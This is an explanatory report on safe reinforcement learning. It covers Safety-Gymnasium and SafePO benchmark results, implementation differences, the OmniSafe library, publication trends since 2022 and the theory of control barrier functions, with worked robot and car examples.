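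- In multi-agent tasks, several policies control different joints of the same body. They share one reward, but each has its own cost limits.
- In the hand tasks, one robotic hand catches a falling ball and throws it to another, which has to put it in the right place.

One of the hand tasks limits a forefinger joint to 10 degrees either way, although the joint can move 20. Every step outside the limit counts as one violation. The limit is fairly arbitrary, since moving to 11 degrees does no harm, but it tests whether an algorithm can stay within a limit while doing something difficult. The hand tasks run on a graphics processor, which can simulate many copies at once.

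Ji and colleagues repeated the 2019 forecast that training would move from simulators to the real world. Their benchmark still runs entirely in simulation, and they acknowledged that its results may not carry over to complex real applications.

### Sixteen algorithms in 54 environments

The group released SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization) with the benchmark and ran SafePO's 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Forty were navigation tasks and 14 were velocity tasks, eight of which had several agents.

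The safe algorithms did well on the velocity tasks. Ordinary PPO ignored the speed limit almost completely, and its ant incurred 38 times the permitted cost. Averaged over the six single-agent velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. Much of that loss of reward is unavoidable, because the tasks reward speed and the constraint limits it. The safe algorithms met the limit in 44 of 48 results, although Ji and colleagues wrote that every one met it on these tasks. In the worst of the four exceptions, TRPO-Lagrangian's humanoid incurred 2.38 times the permitted cost.

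Results on navigation were far more erratic. On the 20 navigation tasks in the main results, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 6, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each exceeded it in 12. OpenAI's 2019 experiments had shown a wide gap between TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. There is no gap by this count, although CPO still exceeded the limit by more on average. The two studies used different robots, tasks and code, so this doesn't refute the 2019 result, but it suggests that the result depended a good deal on the setup. With several agents, the Lagrangian method again looked clearly better. It met the limit on all seven tasks listed, while the multi-agent version of CPO exceeded it on four.

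When the task was pressing buttons, no safe algorithm earned more than 27% of PPO's reward with any of the five robots, and most earned close to nothing. On one pushing task, however, a Lagrangian algorithm called RCPO earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO while staying under the limit. A constraint can't raise the best possible reward, so PPO must have learned that task badly. The study reports all rewards relative to PPO's, so a high score may only mean that PPO did poorly.

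Ji and colleagues link the erratic results to randomness in the navigation tasks, whose layout changes each episode. During training, PPO-Lagrangian also spent more time than CPO far above the limit and far below it. Adding a PID controller reduced the time it spent far above, as Stooke and colleagues had found on the older benchmark.

### The same algorithm in different code

Papers present an algorithm as a set of equations. Running it requires dozens of smaller choices about network sizes, step sizes and the order of calculations, and these greatly affect the results. To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues compared it with older code for the same algorithms, including OpenAI's starter agents and a library called RL-Safety-Algorithms. The table gives four of their results. The first number in each cell is the reward as a fraction of PPO's, and the second is the cost as a multiple of the limit,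 so a second number above 1 is a violation.

| Algorithm and task | SafePO | OpenAI's starter agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, Point pressing buttons | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| CPO, humanoid running | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.83 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, humanoid running | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Point reaching goals | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.66 / 0.77 | not tested |

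For example, a humanoid trained with TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO learned to run but far exceeded the speed limit. In OpenAI's code, it hardly ran at all. In the third library, it ran about as well as in SafePO and met the limit. Someone who had only one of these libraries would conclude that the algorithm is unsafe, ineffective or satisfactory, depending on which library it was.

Chance explains some of the difference, because each result comes from only a few training runs, but a gap as large as 0.05 versus 0.71 in reward is hard to attribute to chance alone. A new method reported to beat CPO may therefore have beaten only one implementation of it.

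Ji and colleagues judged that SafePO did at least as well as the older code. Their summary score divides the average reward by the average cost, and SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 against 0.41 for OpenAI's version. But this is a poor score for safe RL. It gives credit for pushing the cost far below the limit, which the constraint doesn't require, and it lets a very low cost on one task make up for a violation on another. Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, OpenAI's older code wins the last row of the table, with more reward and no violation.

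### OmniSafe

OmniSafe, from the same group, is meant to save researchers from rewriting this code. It offers more than 30 algorithms through one interface, according to the list reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. A researcher can train PPO-Lagrangian on a Safety-Gymnasium task with a few lines of Python. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

The range of algorithms in OmniSafe matters more than their number. OmniSafe includes the two kinds that Ray and colleagues had suggested trying next, those that store past experience and those that learn a model of the environment. It also includes offline algorithms, which learn from recorded data without acting during training.

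OmniSafe relies on two layers of code, the Wrapper and the Adapter. The Wrapper makes small adjustments to the environment, such as rescaling the actions. The Adapter controls how an algorithm interacts with the environment, so the algorithm needn't change when the form of the problem does. Sauté RL, for example, adds the remaining cost budget to the state so that the policy can take it into account. To turn an ordinary constrained problem into a Sauté problem, a researcher only has to swap the Adapter. OmniSafe can also run several training processes in parallel. Each one gathers its own experience, and at regular intervals they combine their gradients (the directions in which to change the network) and synchronize their weights.

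SafePO keeps each algorithm's code in its own file, so a student who wants to know exactly what CPO does can read that file. SafePO also includes multi-agent algorithms, which are not on OmniSafe's list. OmniSafe splits each algorithm across shared components, which makes methods easier to combine but probably makes any one of them harder to follow. OmniSafe's README names six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used it, most of them at leading conferences.

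### Benchmarks for other purposes

Safety-Gymnasium suits researchers who treat the robot as a black box and have the algorithm learn everything from experience. Control engineers usually start with equations for how the machine moves, so their obvious choice is safe-control-gym, from the University of Toronto lab behind the survey by Brunke and colleagues. It has only two kinds of machine, a cart that balances a pole and a small four-rotor drone, but it gives the controller a symbolic model of each, made of formulas that a program can manipulate. A safety filter needs something like this to predict where an action will lead.

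According to Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym*, the Toronto suite includes conventional controllers, RL algorithms and safety filters, so researchers can compare them on the same task. They can also disturb the machine's inputs or change its physical parameters to test whether a controller stays safe when its model of the machine is slightly wrong. Safety-Gymnasium has much more variety but is much less useful for this kind of test.

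GUARD, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, competes more directly with Safety-Gymnasium. It combines a wide choice of robots, tasks and constraints with its own versions of the main algorithms. Bullet-Safety-Gym, another competitor, used a free physics engine when MuJoCo was awkward to install. Its developer has since archived it, and its front page on Ecosyste.ms now directs users to Safety-Gymnasium. DSRL is a collection of 38 datasets for offline learning, recorded in Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive, according to its GitHub page.

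The newest suites focus on Safety-Gymnasium's weaknesses. They include CRAX, which scores violations during training separately, and the parallel version of Safety Gym's goal tasks.

### Maintenance in 2026

People still download Safety-Gymnasium. In October 2026, pepy.tech's *safety-gymnasium* page listed 2,746 downloads in the previous 30 days and 93,769 in total. The number of users is certainly much smaller, because these figures include automated downloads. For example, the first test version had 552 downloads in one quarter, though few people can have had a good reason to install it.

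Development has nearly stopped, though. The last release, version 1.2.0, came out on 22 August 2023, before the group had presented the benchmark at NeurIPS. By February 2025 the project had 70 commits (recorded changes to the code), and the latest was nine months old, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*. At least 65 of the 70 date from the project's first year. In the year to about September 2025, outsiders and maintainers proposed five changes, of which two were accepted. The Toronto lab accepted 14 of 30 over roughly the same period.

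Safety-Gymnasium has also begun to repeat the history of Safety Gym. It requires exact versions of several other packages, including MuJoCo 2.3.0 and an old release of pygame. Because of pygame, it didn't work with Python 3.11, and its front page still warned users about this in 2025. Python's developers planned to end support for 3.10, the newest version that did work, in October 2026. The later vision and multi-agent tasks were too large for the usual package index, so the group told users to download them by hand. Version 1.0.0, which lacks those tasks, accounts for 43% of recent downloads.

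Despite these problems, Safety-Gymnasium is still usable and maintained. A March 2026 copy of the GitHub page for PKU-Alignment, the name under which Yang's group publishes its code, lists an update to the benchmark on 4 December 2025 and 12 open issues. The group's other two safe RL projects have been updated less recently. SafePO's last recorded change was on 20 March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and OmniSafe had gone about a year without a change by May 2026, according to SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment*.

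The group has mostly moved on to language models. In July 2026, PKU-Alignment described itself as a team that works on alignment techniques for large language models, although SafePO, OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium were still among the four projects at the top of its page. Its recently updated projects are a better guide to its current work. Of the ten most recently updated as of March, seven are about language models or models that also handle images and other media, two are about robots that such models control, and one is Safety-Gymnasium.

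The group that rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium was interested in AI alignment from the start, and its paper on the benchmark mentioned using safe RL to make language models less toxic. In May 2023, three months before the last release of Safety-Gymnasium, the group opened the repository for Safe RLHF, which trains language models under a cost limit. Several researchers worked on both projects. The main benchmark of safe RL thus passed from one group concerned with alignment to another. Of the projects described here, the Toronto suite is the one that belongs to robotics, and it was more active than Safety-Gymnasium in 2025.

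## Where safe reinforcement learning has been published since 2022

The history of the benchmarks doesn't settle whether safe RL as a whole withdrew into robotics and control engineering after 2022. Such a withdrawal could mean that machine-learning conferences now publish fewer papers on safe RL, that robotics and control conferences publish more, or that researchers no longer call the work AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a count of safe RL papers by venue and year, which would directly test the first two. The available evidence shows that machine-learning conferences still accept safe RL papers and that control engineers were turning to learning well before 2022. The clearest change is in whether researchers call the work AI safety, and even that depends on how broadly people define the term.

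### Machine-learning conferences

Since 2022, safe RL has appeared in at least two of the three leading machine-learning conferences, which are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS accepted Safety-Gymnasium for its datasets and benchmarks track in 2023, according to the references in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. ICLR accepted ActSafe, a method for active exploration under safety constraints, in 2025 and the work of Wendl and colleagues on policy priors in 2026, according to the references in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which had published a survey of safe RL in 2015, published OmniSafe in 2024.

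So some of the work stayed in machine learning. These examples can't show whether the amount published there shrank, because conferences this large have a few papers on almost any topic.

Because the conferences have grown, "fewer papers" could also mean either a smaller number or a smaller share. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 3,669 main-track papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025, according to the figures in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026). If 30 of the papers in 2020 and 60 of those in 2025 were about safe RL, the number would have doubled, but the share would have fallen from 0.82% to 0.49%.

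*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a literature review, could serve as the first half of a proper count. It searched six digital libraries for "safe reinforcement learning", "safe RL", and RL combined with terms for risk sensitivity or risk management. But the search ended in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The review also kept only papers from AI-related venues, so even an updated version would miss a move to control conferences.

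### Robotics and control conferences

Robotics researchers publish mainly at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS) and the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). Control engineers publish at the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC), the American Control Conference (ACC) and the European Control Conference (ECC). Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC) is a newer conference for work that combines control with machine learning.

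*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count for any of these. It reports a search of a bibliographic database for papers with "learning" in the title at CDC and the American and European control conferences from 2010 to 2025, and finds that learning-based methods became more common there. This is a crude measure of safe RL because the search didn't filter for safety. It also included papers on iterative learning control, a decades-old technique for machines that repeat the same movement, and papers on learning a model of a machine without using RL.

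Schoellig and colleagues also reviewed the special sessions on learning-based control that the lead authors organize at CDC. From 2016 to 2025, 30 sessions included 182 papers, or about 18 a year. Their keyword analysis groups safe RL with other RL, so it gives no separate figure for safe RL. The total also depends partly on how many sessions the organizers chose to propose. The review does not cover ICRA, IROS or CoRL.

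Control conferences probably publish more safe RL than they did ten years ago because they publish more work on learning of every kind, which doesn't mean the papers moved there from somewhere else. The growth can't have begun as a retreat from language models, because it started too early. The CDC sessions began in 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and IROS published a paper on safe RL for autonomous vehicles in 2018. When Brunke and colleagues surveyed safe learning for robots, they already saw "a steep rise" over the previous five years, with contributions from both control and RL researchers.

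A few events from one group are weak evidence that safe reinforcement learning has retreated from machine learning venues. The Toronto lab behind safe-control-gym lists its past events on *Safe robot learning*, a page of its website. They include a workshop at NeurIPS in 2021, a workshop at ICRA and a competition at IROS in 2022, and a workshop at CDC in 2023. These events suggest a move from machine learning to robotics and then to control, but the lab has always been a robotics lab, and its leader, Angela Schoellig, had already spoken about safe learning at a control congress in 2020.

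A direct count would be feasible, but it would have to apply the same criteria to every conference's proceedings for every year and report both the number of papers and their share. A title search would miss relevant work. *Constrained Policy Optimization* has neither "safe" nor "reinforcement learning" in its title, and a control engineer may describe very similar work without using either term. Having a language model read the abstracts would work better, and researchers already count AI safety papers this way. Until someone does the same for safe RL, the idea that the field moved from NeurIPS to ICRA is only an impression.

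### The "AI safety" label

Safe exploration accounted for few AI safety papers even when it was a prominent topic. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas. They classed safe exploration as a low-volume topic, but it was growing and they expected it to become more active. They listed one survey of safe exploration and eight of interpretability.

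Two years later, a much larger search found no cluster of papers that was mainly about safe exploration. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by their citations to one another. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. "Safe exploration" was one of their ten keywords for robustness, the study of systems that usually work but fail under certain conditions. The search led to three clusters of robustness research with 6,154 papers in total. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The other two mixed adversarial examples with data poisoning or with testing and verification.

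That study came out nine months before ChatGPT, so the boom that followed can't explain the result, but the study's method might. The keywords didn't include "safe reinforcement learning", and a cluster qualified only if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword. Toner and Acharya warned that some research on learning rewards could be hidden inside a general cluster on deep RL. The same could easily be true of research on safe exploration.

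Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched more broadly for *AI Safety for Everyone* and got very different results. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They ran the final search on 1 November 2023, added papers by following references from influential work, and kept 383 after screening. When they mapped which terms tended to occur together in titles and abstracts, safe RL formed one of four clusters, alongside supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and a large cluster about people and society. Most of the safe RL studies tested their methods in simulation.

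Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they addressed. Unsafe exploration was the fifth most common of eight types, ahead of adversarial attacks, the topic that had dominated CSET's robustness clusters. The contrast with CSET shows how much these results depend on the search. The search terms included both "reinforcement learning" and "safe", so the query would find a typical safe RL paper whether or not its authors considered themselves AI safety researchers. The screening required each paper to state a need for safe AI algorithms, but many robotics papers can do that. The review therefore shows that safe RL fits a broad definition of AI safety, but it ends too early to show whether the label faded afterwards.

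The same researchers later expanded the collection to 1,780 papers by July 2025 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), drawing on 35 organizations and some individual researchers. They reported that unsafe exploration was still "widely looked at". One of the organizations was the Safe Robotics Lab, so at least some robotics still counted as AI safety.

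This study could either overstate or understate the amount of work on the topic. Its category for unsafe exploration is larger because it includes mistakes in specifying goals and rewards, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had treated as a different kind of problem. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, which probably removed a good deal of work on particular robots.

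When AI safety is defined more narrowly, safe exploration can disappear as a category. Silva had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, using their titles and abstracts. The model found 2,182 papers on AI safety and sorted them into 19 subdomains, none of which was safe exploration. The first stage of screening selected papers on AI safety or AI ethics, and a second language model agreed in 98% of cases about which to keep, so random errors are probably not the main concern.

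Silva's definition of safety matters much more. Silva counted work on highly capable systems and the dangers of misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and put research on the reliability of narrow models in a separate class. A paper on a robot that avoids obstacles would most likely end up in that class or under general machine learning. The count also left out journals and the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, so it would have missed OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium under any definition of safety.

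Another classification from 2026 used a similar method on 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety and assigned each to one of 17 subdomains. Safe exploration was not one of them, although papers on it could be under another heading. A survey of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 is even less useful here. It sorted the papers into nine approaches, but it covered only research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, so it left out work on smaller accidents, such as a robot knocking over vases.

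A missing category is weak evidence that researchers have neglected a topic. Silva found only two papers on AI control (using AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm) and one on biological risks. Both are prominent concerns in AI safety, but much of the research on them appears outside conference proceedings.

Lists compiled by hand may be a better guide to what people mean by AI safety, but they differ in how they treat safe reinforcement learning. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* has an entry for "Safe reinforcement learning & control", with constrained Markov decision processes and safe exploration as examples. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a wide-ranging review of AI safety, lists 11 papers under "RL safety", but describes the topic as reward learning, goal misgeneralization (when an agent carries a wrong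 goal into new situations) and specification gaming (when it exploits a loophole in its instructions). All three concern agents that end up with the wrong objective. This list therefore covers the flawed rewards that Leike and colleagues wanted to prioritize instead of safe exploration.

Automated maps of the literature don't resolve the disagreement. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which draws on about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, lists data poisoning, fairness and several other topics as notable clusters, but not safe RL. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* finds a reinforcement learning cluster in papers up to June 2025, but that cluster could include a lot besides safe exploration.

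On balance, the label has become less prominent in AI safety. In 2016 safe exploration was one of five problems on the field's best-known list, and several detailed classifications now leave it out. But the change is in emphasis and in how researchers define AI safety, and those who define it broadly still include safe exploration.

### Language models and the growth of AI safety

Part of the explanation is that AI safety grew so fast that safe exploration's share of the field could have shrunk even if the number of papers on it had not. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, with a jump from 160 to 580 between 2023 and 2024. If ten papers a year had been about safe exploration throughout, they would have made up 29% of the total in 2020 and 0.8% in 2025.

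Most of the growth was in other areas. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Over the period, the research also shifted towards attacking and constraining language models. The timing and the change of direction in the Peking University group that built Safety-Gymnasium both fit the view that laboratories and funders drew attention away from safe RL.

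The role of funders is less certain. In the classification of 55,794 papers, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth thus came from researchers whom safety funders do not support directly, though those funders may still have influenced which problems seemed important.

Safe RL had other sources of funding. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* was funded in part by NCCR Automation, a publicly funded Swiss research centre. One paper is weak evidence about a whole field, but it shows how robotics and control researchers could carry on when AI safety funders lost interest.

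### Why the work suited robots and control engineers

Another explanation is that robots make safety easier to define. Schoellig and colleagues write the general control problem in this form:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad g(x_k, u_k) \le 0.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the machine at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The function $f$ gives the next state, and $g$ expresses the safety requirement. If a robot has to stay at least half a metre from a person, $g$ can be 0.5 minus the distance between them in metres. At a distance of 0.8 metres, $g$ is −0.3 and the robot is safe. At 0.3 metres, $g$ is 0.2 and the robot has violated the requirement.

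The robot can measure that distance, and the harm the rule prevents is physical and easy to recognize. An engineer may not know $f$ exactly, but can estimate it from data and allow for the error. Much work on safe RL relies on a state and a constraint like these.

This explains why the methods suit robots, but not why anything changed after 2022. Robots were just as measurable in 2016, when AI safety researchers took up safe exploration as a general problem. RL agents in games and simulated robots were then the most natural place to study it. Once language models became the main concern, AI safety researchers had a reason to switch to studying them that roboticists lacked. The two explanations explain more together than either does alone.

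The third explanation is that control engineers had their own safety tradition and never needed the AI safety label. They had long used methods such as system identification and adaptive control to model unknown systems from data, and they had mathematical tools for proving that a machine would stay stable and within its limits. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote that the safe RL cluster mirrors the principles of control theory. If an engineer presents a paper at CDC that adds a neural network to a controller and proves that the system remains safe, that paper continues the older tradition. It was never part of AI safety, so its presence there is not evidence of a withdrawal.

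This seems to best explain the work at control conferences, and the growth of language-model research best explains why the label has faded. Together, these explanations suggest that safe RL mostly stayed where it was while AI safety grew in another direction. Some researchers switched topics, but the available counts don't show a mass move from machine learning to robotics.

The older tradition also has different standards for a solution. In an overview of learning methods, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantees for model-free RL, the family that includes PPO and CPO. They call the constraints in a constrained Markov decision process "soft" and list them with barrier functions and safety filters as ways to make model-based RL safer. Safety Gym's limit allowed some unsafe steps, whereas a control engineer would usually first identify the states the machine must never enter,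 then look for a controller that provably keeps it out of them.

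## Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) assigns each state of a machine a number that is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. A safety filter uses the CBF to identify actions that would make this number fall too fast, and replaces them. Valid CBFs are hard to find, but with one and an accurate model, engineers can prove that the machine never leaves its safe set. A constraint that holds only on average can't give this guarantee.

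### The barrier condition

Most of the theory deals with control-affine systems, in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the action. The function $f$ describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and $g$ describes what the action adds. Common models of cars, drones and walking robots have this form.

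The designer chooses a function $h$ and takes the safe set to be $C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. This set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it from then on. One way to achieve this is to forbid $h$ from falling when it is exactly zero, but a filter built on that rule would do nothing until the last moment. Forbidding $h$ from ever falling would also work, but then a robot could never move closer to an obstacle, however far away it was. The CBF condition lies between the two:

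$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The left side is the fastest rate at which any action in the available set $U$ can make $h$ rise. The designer chooses the positive rate constant $\alpha$. The general theory replaces $\alpha h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero. If the condition holds at every state, $h$ is a CBF, and the filter can always find an action that keeps $h$ from falling faster than $\alpha h$. With these actions, $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so if the system starts safe, $h$ never becomes negative.

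Suppose a wheeled robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and the policy sets its speed directly. If $d$ is the distance to the wall and $u$ is the speed towards it, $d$ falls at the rate $u$. With $h = d - 1$, an action is allowed if

$$-u \ge -\alpha\,(d-1), \quad\text{or}\quad u \le \alpha\,(d-1).$$

At a distance of 3 metres with $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 2 m/s. If the policy outputs 5 m/s, the filter cuts it to 2 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s at 2 metres and to 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres, so the robot slows smoothly and never reaches the 1-metre line. With $\alpha = 3$, the limit at 3 metres would be 6 m/s, and the filter would not change the policy's 5 m/s.

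The condition also moves the robot back toward the safe set if it has left it. If the robot ends up 0.8 metres from the wall, $h$ is −0.2 and the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s or faster. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the theory, stresses that this is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of its safe set.

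The proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real one holds each action until its next update. With $\alpha = 2$ and one update per second, the robot could set off from 3 metres at 4 m/s and hit the wall before the filter ran again. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) proved in *CBF-RL* that when the policy sets the robot's velocity directly, the guarantee carries over to discrete steps with an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough in practice.

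### Finding the closest permitted action

To change the policy's proposal as little as possible, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The policy proposes an action $u_{\text{prop}}$. The filter searches the permitted actions $u$ for the one closest to the proposal, by minimizing the squared distance $\lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$, and sends the result, $u^*$, to the motors. This is a quadratic program (QP), because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$. Computers can solve such problems hundreds of times a second.

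With a single constraint and no limits on the action, there is even a formula. Write the constraint as $a \cdot u \ge b$, where $a = g^\top \nabla h$ and $b = -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot f$. If the proposal violates it, the answer is

$$u^* = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{b - a\cdot u_{\text{prop}}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a.$$

For the robot at 3 metres, $a = -1$ and $b = -2$, which gives 5 + (−2 + 5) × (−1) = 2 m/s. If the robot were also moving along the wall at 3 m/s, that speed would not change, because $a$ points directly away from the wall.

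### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a set is forward invariant, a result that others rediscovered several times. In the 2000s, researchers introduced barrier certificates to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate proves that a system can't get from its starting states to an unsafe one, but the controller has to be fixed in advance. The first functions called "control barrier functions" extended the idea to systems whose actions are still to be chosen. They required an action that keeps $h$ from falling. This is the rule under which the wheeled robot could never approach the wall.

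Ames and several collaborators relaxed that rule by allowing $h$ to fall at a rate of up to $\alpha h$. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined the new condition with a quadratic program and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. For cruise control, the barrier can be $h = D - \tau v$, where $D$ is the gap to the car ahead, $v$ the speed of the car behind and $\tau$ a minimum time gap. With $\tau = 2$ seconds, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of at least 40 metres.

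The driver also wants to travel at a chosen speed, which may conflict with keeping the gap. The program therefore lets the car miss the speed target with a penalty, while the gap remains a hard constraint. Researchers have since applied CBFs to drones, teams of robots, legged robots walking on stepping stones, and text generation.

### When the barrier has to include the braking distance

A car's speed can't change instantly, which makes the barrier harder to design. A car driving towards a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If $h$ is simply the distance to the wall, $d$, its rate of change is $-v$, where $v$ is the car's speed. The action is now the acceleration $u$ towards the wall, which doesn't appear in that expression, so the quadratic program can't choose $u$ to satisfy the barrier condition.

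The relative degree of a constraint is the number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the action appears. It is one for the wheeled robot and two for the car, whose acceleration changes its speed, which then changes the distance. A high-order CBF first defines $h_1 = \dot{h} + p_1 h$, which for the car is $p_1 d - v$, and then applies the barrier condition to $h_1$ with a second constant $p_2$. With both constants equal to 1, the limit on acceleration is $u \le d - 2v$.

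That limit contains the action but takes no account of how well the car can brake. At 20 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, both $h$ and $h_1$ are at least zero, so the state counts as safe, although the car would need 40 metres to stop. A better barrier subtracts the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} = d - \frac{v^2}{10}, \qquad \dot{h} = -v - \frac{v}{5}\,u.$$

Full braking ($u = -5$) gives $\dot{h} = 0$, so it satisfies the condition whenever $h$ is at least zero. The table gives the highest acceleration each barrier allows at 10 m/s, with all constants equal to 1. Negative numbers mean braking.

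| Distance to wall | Barrier with braking distance | High-order barrier on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 12 m | −4 m/s² | −8 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −10 m/s² |

At 12 metres the car can still stop in time, but the high-order barrier requires more braking than the car can produce, so the quadratic program has no solution.

Ames and colleagues describe a general way to build barriers that respect such limits. The designer chooses a backup manoeuvre $\beta$, such as full braking or a swerve, and a measure of safety $\rho$, such as the distance to the wall. The barrier is the lowest value that $\rho$ would reach if the machine began the manoeuvre now:

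$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\; \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big),$$

where $\phi_\beta(\tau, x)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre. For the car, this gives exactly $d - v^2/10$. For a complicated machine, the filter has to compute both $h$ and its gradient by simulation, which gets expensive as the number of state variables grows.

A four-rotor drone has relative degree four when the constraint concerns its position. The drone's torques change its rate of rotation, which changes its tilt, which changes the direction of thrust and so its acceleration. Earlier filters usually corrected only the acceleration and left a separate controller to produce it, but that controller might not be able to tilt the drone quickly enough. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) differentiated the barrier four times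 so that the filter could correct thrust and torque directly.

They tested the filter in 300 simulated environments, 100 each with 12, 20 and 28 obstacles. The drone's planner ignored the obstacles, so only the filter kept the drone from hitting them. The drone reached its goal in 88, 84 and 89 environments, respectively, and got stuck in the other 39. It never collided, which is a good result, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%.

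Liu and colleagues then flew a real drone three times among nine cylinders, with the filter running on board 250 times a second. The drone reached the goal each time without a collision, but in one flight the lowest barrier value was 0.003, so it came very close to the edge of the padded zone around an obstacle. These flights show that the calculation is fast enough for real hardware, but they give little evidence of how often the filter would fail.

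### Reinforcement learning behind a barrier

The model that a filter relies on is never exact. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, had the filter learn the model's errors while the policy learned the task. They wrote the next state as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the engineer's rough model in discrete time and $d$ is the unknown remainder. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, estimates $d$ from experience. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for an unfavourable value of $d$ within that margin. Suppose the wheeled robot moves 0.3 m/s faster than commanded, with a standard error of 0.1. A filter that allows for two standard errors plans for an excess of 0.5 and cuts the command to 1.5 m/s instead of 2. As data accumulate,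 the margin shrinks and the filter becomes less cautious.

Cheng and colleagues also changed how the policy learns. If a policy's output would steer a car into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an update based on the original output starts from an action the car never took. Their algorithm trains a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and adds that network's output to the policy's, so that learning continues from the safe action.

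They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Without the filter, two standard RL algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, went well outside the safe region while they learned. With the filter, neither left it. At first the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the region, but by the end of training the policy balanced it without corrections from the filter.

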